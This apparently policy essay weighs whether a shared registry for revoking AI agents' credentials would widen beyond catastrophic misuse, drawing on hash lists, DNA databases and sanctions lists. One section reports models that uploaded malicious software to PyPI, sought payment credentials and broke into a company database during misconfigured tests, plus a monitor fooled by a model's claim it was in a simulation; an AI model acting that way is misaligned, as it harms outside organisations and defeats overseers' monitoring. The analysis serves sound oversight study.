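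In an August blog post, NIST recommended giving agents their own identifiers, linked to whoever operated them, and noted that many vendors were building systems that support agent registries. In September, NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) finalised advice on access tokens for federal cloud systems, including how to revoke them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). On 27 October, NIST published a post on design principles for managing agents' identities (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*).

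NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Under these practices, organisations should be able to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" and should notify affected parties and the government. Operators stop their own agents, and the practices do not describe a registry that other services would obey.

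The agencies are concerned with agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. Their definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an operator or an attacker, so it would not cover a person deliberately using an agent to build a weapon.

| Proposal | Who could stop the agent | Grounds | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs, 2024 | Each service, or the deployer | Malfunction or abuse | Accountability and incident response |
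| Agent certificates, 2025 | Undecided | Undecided | Trust between agents and others |
| Global revocation layer, 2025 | Whoever controls the layer | Its policies | Security and accountability |
| Hardware-based registry, 2026 | Each service, for itself | Its own rules | Fake identities |
| NIST identity project, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Cybersecurity and productivity |
| Joint agency practices, 2026 | The operator | Harmful actions nobody instructed | Control of advanced agents |

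These proposals present agent credentials mainly as a way to address ordinary fraud, errors and accountability, rather than catastrophic misuse. Hash lists, by contrast, began with some of the worst content online and later covered less extreme material. Using a cutoff to prevent biological attacks would probably mean adding a more serious purpose to a system that others had built for everyday use.

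### What the 2026 incidents add to the case

The danger of agents attacking outside services became more concrete in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems. The incidents happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

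The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model first needed an email address. It tried to buy a phone number for the registration by using credentials for payment services and looking for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

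This is a good argument for a shared cutoff. The model used or tried to use payment services, an email provider, PyPI and a company's database, whose operators could each see only part of what it was doing. With a common identifier, a warning from one could have reached the others. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so there would also have been time to act.

Nobody raised the alarm in time. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, and in August it found a fourth, from January. PyPI let the model register with a disposable email address and did not require an agent credential. A registry would have helped only if someone had noticed the attack and the services already refused unregistered agents.

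Anthropic could also have stopped these agents itself. It says its newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, although one monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A shared cutoff that relied on similar monitors could miss attacks for the same reason.

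Similar incidents occurred in other tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

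Newer models did better, but not well enough to replace other defences. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

These incidents support having a way to stop agents that exceed their instructions, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse because nobody had directed the models to attack those organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases of deliberate misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, cyber operations, scams and influence operations.

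A shared cutoff could help against someone who used an agent to order laboratory supplies, if the suppliers checked the agent's credential. It would do little against someone who only asked a model for instructions, because no other service would be involved. In that case, the company running the model has to refuse the request or close the account.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, but the withdrawal affected Americans as well.

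The administration already had a less forceful policy, a voluntary framework set up by an executive order that month. Developers could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. As Just Security explained, the order stated that it did not create a mandatory licensing system, which would have required an existing legal basis or a new law from Congress. The government could therefore call its overall approach voluntary and still use export controls against a particular risk.

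A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. This could have been a serious reason to act, since Fable 5 was based on a model with advanced hacking abilities. But in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critic called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had used no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The critic also argued that export controls were not designed for this, and that the government's hostility towards Anthropic made its motives hard to judge.

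The models returned after 19 days. Anthropic may have fixed a dangerous weakness, or the government may have had too little evidence to keep them offline. Outsiders can't tell which is more likely without seeing the jailbreak report and the reasons for lifting the restrictions.

Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration and suggests that such restrictions could benefit Chinese competitors. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. After June, a company had reason to fear the consequences of refusing a request, even if it was formally free to do so.

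The government reportedly completed the framework in early August without publishing it. That month, Tech Policy Press argued that the framework should decide which models to cover by combining any initial threshold with tests for dangerous capabilities and reports of incidents. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

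### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The second case began with a dispute over military use of Anthropic's AI. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Citing national security, the government rejected any restrictions, Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both acted through social media posts that cited no legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). The Pentagon then issued designations under two laws with separate routes to court. Anthropic (2026) identifies both laws in its appeal brief.

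| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Blocked for the time being |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Left in force for the time being |
| August | Federal court in California | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Found unconstitutional |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Upheld, 2–1 |

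In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with interference in military decisions during a war. MeriTalk reports that the designation prevented contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. It resembles a shared cutoff more closely than the export-control case does, because one body's decision made many organisations refuse the same supplier. But it applied to a company's products for a particular kind of work, regardless of what any individual agent had done.

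In August, the California court found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public comments about safe uses of Claude, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In September, the appeals court majority in Washington instead accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

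The government's concern is understandable, since a military that depends on a model would not want the supplier to change or disable it during an operation. But a developer needs the same kind of control to stop a dangerous agent. A cutoff would therefore need rules about which customers it could affect, and governments might demand exemptions for themselves.

The August ruling gave Anthropic only limited protection because the second designation remained in force. Overlapping powers can let a government keep a restriction in place after losing one case, even when a court has found a closely related measure retaliatory.

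### From safety to copied models

AI companies also share information that could help them act against the same users. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced AI. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to exchange information about "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, and the companies were looking for attempts that broke their terms of service.

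The companies have a clear commercial interest in stopping such copying. US authorities estimate that it costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Distillation is a common technique and not itself illegal, as Reuters notes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), so the companies were cooperating to enforce their own contracts.

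There is also a safety argument for preventing copying, because a copy can gain some of the original model's abilities without its safeguards. The case is therefore more ambiguous than a simple move from public safety to private profit, but an institution that companies had founded for safety was now also protecting their revenue.

FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) welcomed the cooperation and called for more explicit government oversight to help companies share more information. It describes a plan to detect and publicly report copying, not a common list of banned users. But if the companies exchanged details of suspicious accounts, each could close the matching accounts on its own service. For someone who needed those companies' models, this could have much the same effect as a shared cutoff, even if no registry had revoked a credential.

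## Would an agent cutoff mechanism widen? The argument step by step

Nobody has yet built a shared cutoff for AI agents, so any forecast of how its remit would change has to rest on general reasoning and the history of other systems. The argument that it would widen has four premises:

- Once services have installed the mechanism, each new use is cheap.
- People can stretch the category of misuse that triggers a cutoff.
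- Some organisations gain from stretching it.
- Few people can see the change or resist it.

If these are true, the remit will probably widen. This is a slippery slope argument. Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that people who make such arguments claim only that one step makes the next more likely, not inevitable.

The remit could widen even if one of the premises were false. Ofcom extended hash matching in public, after consultations, so widening doesn't require secrecy, although secrecy makes it easier to widen a remit without giving a fresh justification. It would therefore be wrong to multiply four premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, and conclude that widening has only a 41% chance.

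In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh uses the term "slippery slope" for any case where decision A, which someone may like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Different people may be making the later decision, so he rejects the common reply that a society able to stop now can also stop later. A clear line between A and B is little help if most of those people would rather allow B too.

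*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* raises a cleverer objection. If people are as bad at keeping to distinctions as slippery slope arguments assume, they are also bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, and should avoid them altogether. This objection is fair against a bare prediction that things will get worse, but weaker against Volokh's approach, which requires a specific mechanism that others can check against the evidence.

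### Would new uses be cheap?

Volokh illustrates falling costs with an invented vote on street cameras. In it, 20% of voters oppose cameras altogether, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. The expense puts off 30% of each group that wants cameras, so a proposal for cameras with face recognition would get only 42% of the vote, while plain cameras would get 56%. Once the cameras are up, the expense no longer matters and face recognition passes with 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

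The film studios' use of Cleanfeed in 2011 followed the same pattern, because BT had already paid for the filter. With agents, most of the work would be persuading thousands of services to require and check credentials. After that, adding fraud to the grounds for revocation would take a policy change at the registry but no new software at the services.

The best objection is that deciding on a cutoff costs much more than carrying it out, because someone has to investigate the agent, hear from its operator and pay for mistakes. Court costs limited website blocking in Britain even though the filters were cheap. But a registry could let others do the investigating, as internet providers did when they relied on rights-holders to send new addresses for blocked sites. A bank, for example, could report fraudulent agents. This would make new uses cheap to decide on as well as to enforce, but only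 if the registry accepted other organisations' findings without much checking.

A mechanism can also widen because it works badly. Volokh observes that people who doubt a rule may still want it strictly enforced, because they dislike seeing others ignore it. Companies created the shared database because terrorist videos they had removed kept reappearing on other services. A revoked agent could return without its credential or pose as a human user. Services might respond by refusing all unregistered agents, and then by asking visitors to prove they are human. The mechanism would then affect people who had never used an agent, even if the grounds for revocation stayed the same.

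### Could people stretch the category?

Catastrophic misuse means mass casualties or comparable damage, and people can disagree about what is comparable. Volokh describes how a wish for equal treatment can widen a rule. Some people would rather have no restriction than an unequal one, but once the restriction exists, they want it to cover similar cases. GIFCT's 2021 decision to admit manifestos by attackers outside the UN list fits this pattern well. A registry that cut off agents for helping with biological weapons would soon have to explain why it hadn't cut off an agent that shut down hospitals' computers.

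Rules also widen when they are hard to apply. GIFCT's 2019 incident procedure covered "mass violence", so nobody had to determine an attacker's motive while the footage was spreading. A registry acting in an emergency would have a similar reason to drop any requirement to prove what an agent's user intended.

Existing practice can change opinions too. Volokh suggests that people who lack time to study a question often treat a rule's existence as evidence that it is right. He expects this effect to be stronger on complex subjects, where people defer to experts. Ofcom's reliance on established industry practice may be an example. If services routinely refused agents because a registry listed them, refusing them for one more reason might seem normal.

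A tight definition could prevent some of this. A rule that covered only help with making certain listed pathogens would leave much less to interpretation than a rule about terrorism. Outsiders who checked NCMEC's list, which covers material clearly defined in law, found very few wrong entries.

But lawmakers can extend a precise rule by adding another precise category, as they did with Canada's DNA data bank. *Back to the DNA Bank* (Cape Breton Spectator, 2023) reports that DNA analysis originally focused on violent and sexual offences, but after legal changes in 2008 more than 350 offences qualified for the data bank, including less serious ones. A precise definition therefore protects better against quiet reinterpretation than against open amendment.

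### Who would gain, and who would object?

Police forces would see uses for a cutoff beyond catastrophic misuse, as Europol did for message scanning in 2022. Companies would have commercial reasons to widen it. A shop might want to exclude agents that compare its prices with a competitor's, and an AI company might want to exclude a rival's agents. The registry would also have staff and suppliers who depended on it for work. Volokh argues that new programmes create groups with a stake in their growth. GIFCT fits this pattern only loosely, because it gained its own staff but member companies still controlled its board.

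Success can also encourage further demands. Legislators often can't tell how powerful a campaign is, so they treat its latest victory as evidence of its strength. A possible example is the European Commission's 2017 call for a database of all kinds of illegal content, soon after the terrorist-content database began operating.

Unlike listed images, agents have powerful defenders. AI companies have lawyers, paying customers and access to ministers, while people who share child abuse images have no lobby. Anthropic, for example, challenged the Pentagon's supply-chain designations in two courts. Businesses that depended on agents would also object if a registry could stop their work without warning.

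This is a strong objection, but large developers would mainly defend their own agents. They might welcome a rule that restricted smaller competitors or people running downloaded models. Three of them already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum to counter copying of their models. Commercial opposition may therefore affect who gets cut off more than whether the grounds for cutoffs expand.

### Could people see the change and stop it?

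Volokh thinks people often ignore small changes because they have limited time and don't want to seem extreme. Reporters also lose interest in the sixth or seventh step of a series. GIFCT's incident rules changed in small steps, from an exception for one attack in 2019 to a standing procedure and then to three new incident types in 2025. Each revision was public, but few people outside the field had a reason to follow them all.

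An operator would notice quickly if several services refused its agent, whereas someone whose post disappears may never learn that a shared list was responsible. But each operator would know only about its own case. If the registry's founders had talked about pathogens but most revocations over a year concerned spam, only the people running it could see that.

People can also notice a change without being able to stop it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 was public, yet the models stayed offline for 19 days. Anthropic is a rich company and had much better means of resisting than a student would have if a registry cut off their agent by mistake.

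### What happened to other databases

Several systems outside content moderation also began with a limited purpose. The table compares five of them.

| System | First purpose | Later changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US DNA databases | 1980s: certain sexual and violent offenders | Other offenders; some arrestees by 2006; large-scale collection from immigration detainees after 2020 | Wider |
| Canada's DNA data bank | Mainly violent and sexual offences | More than 350 offences after 2008 | Wider |
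| UK police DNA database | Criminal investigations | Millions of samples destroyed by December 2012 | Narrower |
| Eurodac | 2003: responsibility for asylum claims | Police searches from 2015; wider migration control from 2026 | Wider |
| EU–US terrorist-finance agreement | 2010: investigating terrorist financing | Same stated purpose in the review covering 2018 to 2021 | Unchanged |

In the 1980s, US states began collecting DNA from people convicted of certain sexual and violent crimes (Congressional Research Service, *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice*, 2018). Congress authorised a national database in 1994, and it opened in 1998. By 2006, five states were taking samples from some people who had been arrested but not convicted (Pew Charitable Trusts, *States collecting DNA from arrestees*, 2006). The national database held 54,313 arrestee profiles in December 2006 and about 5 million in February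 2024 (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, *National and State-Level Datasets of United States Forensic DNA Databases 2001–2025*, 2025).

Immigration detainees are a more striking case, because their numbers in the database grew without a new law. President Bush signed the DNA Fingerprint Act in January 2006, but a regulation let the Department of Homeland Security exempt many detainees because it lacked resources. Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database* explains that the Justice Department removed that exemption in 2020. Georgetown Law's *Raiding the Genome* (2024, since updated) reports that the detainee index grew from 23,212 profiles in August 2016 to 3,345,692 in December 2025, more than 17% of the larger index that police compare with crime-scene samples.

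The Justice Department had called this DNA collection a routine way to identify people, like fingerprinting. But in March 2025, a lawyer for the immigration enforcement agency ICE wrote that the collection's "primary purpose" was to build a national DNA database for solving crimes. Many of the people in the index had no criminal conviction.

Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, has expanded through legislation. It opened in January 2003 to help member states decide which of them was responsible for an asylum application (Jacob 2025, *Managing migration through data*). A 2013 law, which applied from July 2015, let police forces and Europol request searches. Jacob overlooks these searches when describing the system under that law as strictly limited to asylum.

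The EU's *2024/1358 Eurodac Regulation* (2024) has applied since 12 June 2026. It adds facial images and new groups to the Eurodac database, including people staying in the EU without permission, and lowers the minimum age for fingerprinting from 14 to six. Governments can also use the data to arrange people's return to other countries. These changes went through the EU's normal legislative process, so they are clear evidence of widening but weaker evidence of function creep.

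The EU-US terrorist-finance agreement is a counterexample. It gives US investigators access to European banking data and entered into force on 1 August 2010 (Wahl, 2019, *Evaluation of the EU-US Agreement on Tracing Terrorist Financing*). The European Parliament had rejected an earlier version that February. Under the revised version, an EU official would monitor the transfers from inside the US Treasury and Europol would check each request, according to *EU US sign SWIFT terror finance deal* (2010), a blog post summarising a Deutsche Welle report.

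The agreement also requires regular joint reviews, and the review teams include representatives of two data protection authorities, according to the European Commission. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports that the Commission was "broadly" satisfied after the review covering December 2018 to November 2021. The programme had produced more than 58,000 leads in about three years, but this heavy use did not by itself change its stated purpose.

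Whether this system stayed narrow depends on where you start counting, because banks created the records to move money and using them to investigate terrorism was already a new purpose. The agreement's record shows that a second purpose can stay limited, at least formally, when outsiders review it and a parliament has shown it will reject a bad deal.

A system can also shrink, as one did in Britain. According to Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending*, the government reported in December 2012 that it had destroyed about 7,753,000 samples linked to the police DNA database. A minister described this as a step towards implementing the new Protection of Freedoms Act. Reversing the earlier growth took legislation and the physical destruction of samples, which is much harder than not collecting them.

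### Why the known cases exaggerate the risk

Three of the five systems in the table widened, but this doesn't mean that 60% of all such systems do. Researchers and journalists write about a database because something has changed or gone wrong, and few publish a study of one that did the same job for twenty years.

Selective study can make widening look much more common than it is. Suppose that 30 of 100 systems widen, and that researchers publish studies of 80% of those but only 10% of the others. The published record would then contain 24 cases of widening and 7 without it, so 77% of published cases would show widening even though the true rate is 30%. Volokh recognised part of this problem and called for studies of cases where a slippery slope seemed plausible but nothing happened.

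All 50 US states collected DNA from some convicted offenders, so their laws provide a better sample than a handful of notorious databases. By April 2016, 48 states collected it after any felony conviction and 42 after at least some misdemeanours, according to NCSL's *Convicted Offender DNA Laws* (2016). But only 28 states had laws on collecting DNA before conviction when *Arrestee DNA* reviewed them, and about half of those states limited collection to certain felonies.

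Almost every state extended DNA collection to more kinds of convicted offender, while many stopped short of people who had only been arrested. This suggests that widening is common but that a meaningful legal boundary can slow it. The states are not 50 independent tests, because they could copy one another's laws and Congress repeatedly broadened what the national database would accept. DNA databases may also be unusually likely to grow, because DNA from each new group of people can help solve crimes unrelated to the reason it was collected.

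Forecasts based on well-known cases can also miss reversals. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009) treated the English and Welsh database as a possible sign of where others were heading. Within four years, the British government had destroyed millions of samples.

### Differences between pictures and agents

A cutoff stops everything an agent would have done next, including harmless work for its user. Unlike a listed picture, an agent can change, so the prediction behind a cutoff can become wrong when the developer fixes a fault or the operator gives new instructions. Mistakes therefore do more harm than they do with listed pictures, and old decisions need regular review.

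Adding new grounds for cutoff would also take less work than extending hash matching to terrorist content, which required someone to collect and hash the videos first. A registry would already have an identifier for every agent in the system, so a new rule could apply to all of them immediately.

Sanctions lists are closer to a cutoff because they name people and organisations. The EU's terrorist list freezes the assets of those on it and bans others from giving them money. In February 2026 it contained only 13 people and 23 groups and entities (Council of the EU, *EU Terrorist List*, 2026), so a list of this kind can stay short when governments have to agree on each entry. But the number of entries doesn't show how many people the rules allow the EU to list. Later that month, the EU broadened the criteria to cover leaders of listed groups and people associated with them, for example through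 financing or recruitment (Pingen, *EU Expands Terrorist Sanctions to Leaders and Support Networks*, 2026).

Catastrophic misuse is also much rarer than the sharing of abuse images. If 10 million agents were in use and 10 were helping to make biological weapons, a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 might find 9 of them, but it would also flag about 100 other agents. Investigators would find that some of these were committing fraud or breaking into computers. The registry would then have evidence of a real crime and the means to stop it, but no authority to do so. The registry would find it hard to explain to the victims why it had let the agent continue.

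Long periods without a genuine case might also create pressure to widen the mechanism. Services might stop maintaining a system they never used, and its supporters could argue for everyday uses to keep it working. A rarely used power can also expand years later. Under the DNA Fingerprint Act, the government collected little DNA from detainees for years and then nearly a million profiles in 2025. But rare use could also help a high threshold survive, because every cutoff would attract attention and staff would not get used to approving hundreds a day.

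The mechanism might also be broad from the start, if companies built it for the everyday purposes in most existing proposals and later extended it to cover biological weapons.

### From biological weapons to election messages

Suppose governments and companies agree on a registry that can revoke an agent's credential only for giving serious help with a biological weapon. Laboratory suppliers, banks, cloud providers and email services all check the registry. Over the next ten years, different groups ask for it to cover cyberattacks, fraud, scraping and election messages.

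The request to cover cyberattacks comes after an agent disables several hospitals' computers. This extension is defensible for attacks that threaten lives or essential services, because the damage can be comparable to the danger the cutoff was built for and a quick suspension could limit it. Server logs may also let investigators trace the attack to a particular agent. The rule would have to exclude security tests the target has authorised, since a test and an attack can look identical from outside. It should also exclude minor intrusions, which the affected service and the agent's developer can usually handle.

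Banks then ask for fraud to be added, pointing out that criminals use the same stolen passwords for hacking and theft. Fraud does real harm, but it is far more common. If the registry now handled 1,000 cases a day and got 1% of them wrong, it would wrongly cut off 3,650 agents a year, and its staff would have little time for each case. A shared list could be justified if only payment companies used it and it had its own standard of proof and a fast appeal. It is much harder to justify cutting a suspected fraudster's agent off from email, medical appointments and every other service.

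The next request comes from publishers whose websites agents are scraping, or copying automatically in bulk. The publishers argue that many scrapers disguise their identity, as fraudsters do. But a website can block a scraper on its own, so a shared cutoff would mainly penalize the scraper by denying it access to other services. Whether the copying is unlawful may depend on the country, the contract and the purpose, since a researcher and a commercial competitor may collect the same pages. Extending the cutoff to scraping is defensible only when the traffic is heavy enough to disrupt a service, and the rule on cyberattacks could already cover severe cases.

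Finally, a government asks the registry to stop agents that send misleading election messages, noting that some of them run networks of fake accounts, as some scrapers do. A narrow rule might be reasonable if it required a court order and covered agents that impersonate election officials and give voters the wrong polling date. It would apply whichever party benefited, because the ground would be impersonation. A general power over misleading messages would not be defensible, because candidates constantly dispute one another's claims and the election could be over before an appeal succeeded.

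Few legislators would agree to expand the registry from biological weapons to election messages in one step. Smaller expansions are easier to accept because each resembles the last. But the resemblance is in the agents' methods, while the case for a total cutoff depends on the severity of the harm. Severity falls sharply when the registry expands from attacks on hospitals to ordinary fraud, so this is the most important place to stop.

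### How likely is each outcome?

These estimates cover the first ten years of a cutoff. They assume that it is initially limited to catastrophic misuse, that many services adopt it, and that the country has independent courts. They are rough judgements because nobody has a representative sample of comparable systems.

Pressure to widen the mechanism is almost certain (above 95%). Europol made its 2022 request before any service had a duty to scan messages. Agents would have many more commercial uses than private messages have, so requests would come from companies as well as police.

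Some formal widening is likely (about 70%). Serious cyberattacks are the most likely addition because there is a good argument for including them. DNA databases and Eurodac suggest that lawmakers often accept requests to widen a system, but the terrorist-finance agreement and the states that did not collect DNA from arrestees are reasons not to put the estimate higher. Much of this widening could be open and justified.

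Political use is less likely. The chance of an official category for misleading political messages is perhaps 4%, assuming a 70% chance of adding cyberattacks, then 60% for fraud, 40% for scraping and 25% for election messages, each only if the previous step has happened. But a government could skip these steps and use a security rule against a company or campaign it disliked. The chance of at least one such case is perhaps 25%. One court has already found one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic retaliatory, although another court upheld the parallel designation.

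## Limits that might keep a cutoff mechanism narrow

A cutoff mechanism's scope is easiest to limit before any service installs it. The founders could restrict cutoffs to a closed list of grounds, set an expiry date, separate listing from enforcement, require several bodies to approve each cutoff, publish the number of cutoffs and allow outside audits. Hash lists and similar systems have had some of these limits, with mixed results.

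### A closed list of grounds

A law could name the only grounds on which a registry may revoke an agent's credential, such as serious help with making a listed pathogen, and let only parliament add more. Registry staff would then have to reject a bank's report of fraud, however convincing.

NCMEC's list comes close to this, because its entries have to meet a legal definition, and its auditors found few mistakes. Britain's Technology Notices also have fixed targets, which only Parliament can change. But courts can read a statute broadly, as in Finland, where a court let the police keep a domestic critic's site on a list meant for foreign sites.

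A registry limited this way would miss serious harms that lawmakers had not foreseen. If the law covered only pathogens and an agent disabled several hospitals' computers, the registry could do nothing until parliament amended the law. The hospitals and the agent's developer would have to stop the agent themselves. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by including life-threatening cyberattacks from the start. That would make the mechanism slightly broader, but it would also make a hasty amendment after the first emergency less likely.

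### Limits on the use of the registry's data

Even if the grounds for a cutoff stayed the same, police could find other uses for the registry's records of credential checks. A year of these records could show that someone's agent had contacted a clinic, a defence lawyer and a political party.

American surveillance law shows why a purpose limit has to cover later use as well as collection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies intercept communications without a warrant if they target foreigners abroad for intelligence purposes. In doing so, they collect messages to and from Americans. In 2022, the law allowed agencies to search this material for purposes beyond intelligence gathering.

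A registry could avoid much of the problem by not collecting data on where agents have been. It could send every service the complete list of revoked credentials, and each service could check the list on its own computers instead of querying the registry about individual agents. At 100 bytes per entry, a list of 10,000 revoked agents would take up one megabyte. However, services would need frequent updates for a cutoff to take effect quickly, and investigators could not use the registry to find out where a dangerous agent had been.

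### Expiry unless renewed

Lawmakers could also make the registry's powers end on a fixed date unless they voted to keep them. Arnold put a provisional two-year limit on his trademark orders in 2014, but the limit applied to particular blocks, not to the court's power to order more.

The EU's permission for voluntary message scanning is a better test because it did expire, in April 2026, and governments and Parliament moved quickly to restore it. Parliament approved an urgent procedure in early July (Lekander, 2026, *EU now one step away from reviving private message scanning rules*). Governments had adopted the new rules by 23 July, 111 days after the old ones ended. The permission now runs until 8 April 2028 (Telecompaper, *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse material*).

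Expiry gave Parliament bargaining power, but Parliament did not get everything it wanted. It had earlier refused to let scanning continue without judicial review. Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* explains that by July Parliament accepted that this would be hard to impose and asked only for the exclusion of encrypted communications. Encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt under the adopted rules, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The renewal therefore kept an existing limit but did not add judicial review. This is only one case, so it is weak evidence of how often legislatures let such powers lapse for good.

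If the law behind an agent registry expired, every revoked agent could be restored on the same day, including the most dangerous. The law could prevent this by ending the power to add cutoffs first and letting existing ones expire separately. Each cutoff should have its own expiry date anyway, since agents change. Renewal votes also give police and companies regular chances to ask for new grounds for cutoffs. And a remit can shrink without an expiry date, as the IWF's did when it dropped two categories of reports.

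### Separating the bodies and requiring several approvals

NCMEC decides what goes on its list, but staff at the services that use the list review matching photos, as Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) describes. So they have a chance to notice a wrong entry.

A bank that received a revoked agent's identifier would have no such chance, because it would see only an ordinary request to pay a bill and not the conversation about a pathogen that led to the cutoff. Separation would therefore protect agents' users less than it protects people who upload pictures, unless the registry also sent the grounds for the cutoff and a summary of the evidence. Even then, most services would probably enforce the cutoff without reading the summary. GIFCT has less separation than NCMEC because its member companies both add entries and act on them.

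Requiring several approvals moves the check to before the cutoff. Suppose three bodies in different countries examine each proposal. Each body approves 90% of justified cutoffs and 2% of unjustified ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Justified cutoffs approved | Unjustified cutoffs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 2% |
| Two bodies must both agree | 81% | 0.04% |
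| Any two of three must agree | 97% | 0.12% |

A two-out-of-three rule does better than a single body on both counts. But this result assumes that the bodies' errors are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Three bodies that relied on the same flawed monitor, such as the one that would have missed the PyPI attack, would make the same mistake. Bodies can also share a political interest, even when they answer to different governments.

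Shared hash lists offer little evidence on whether requiring several parties to approve each entry keeps a list narrow. Apple planned to require submissions from two jurisdictions but withdrew its plan before the rule could take effect, and a single GIFCT member can add an entry. The closest working example is the EU's terrorist list, where governments had to agree on each name but could still broaden the criteria. Approval rules for a cutoff registry should therefore cover changes to the grounds for a cutoff as well as individual cutoffs.

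### What cryptography can prove about a secret list

Outsiders normally can't check a list-keeper's promise that three bodies approved every entry. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents cryptographic protocols that let the public verify some facts about a hidden list. One certifies that outside groups approved the hashes, another proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, and a third ensures that users eventually learn about false matches.

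Such checks require the operator to commit to a definite list, so that it can't show an auditor one version and use another. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes a way to do this for scanning on users' devices. In its design, list-keepers judge the content and an "enforcer" runs the matching system.

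Each list-keeper signs the hashes of the items it considers harmful. The enforcer chooses which signed hashes to use and encrypts them so that nobody can read the list. It then computes one hash from the encrypted list and adds it to a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into a single "root" hash. Any change to the list changes the root. The enforcer signs the root, adds the time and publishes it.

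Every device can check that its list matches the published root, so the enforcer can't secretly give one country or one dissident a different list. If a picture matches an entry, the device decrypts the entry's signatures and ignores the entry unless they are valid. The user can take the picture and the signatures to a journalist or a court to prove who listed it. Signatures expire, so the enforcer can't keep using an entry that its list-keepers have stopped renewing.

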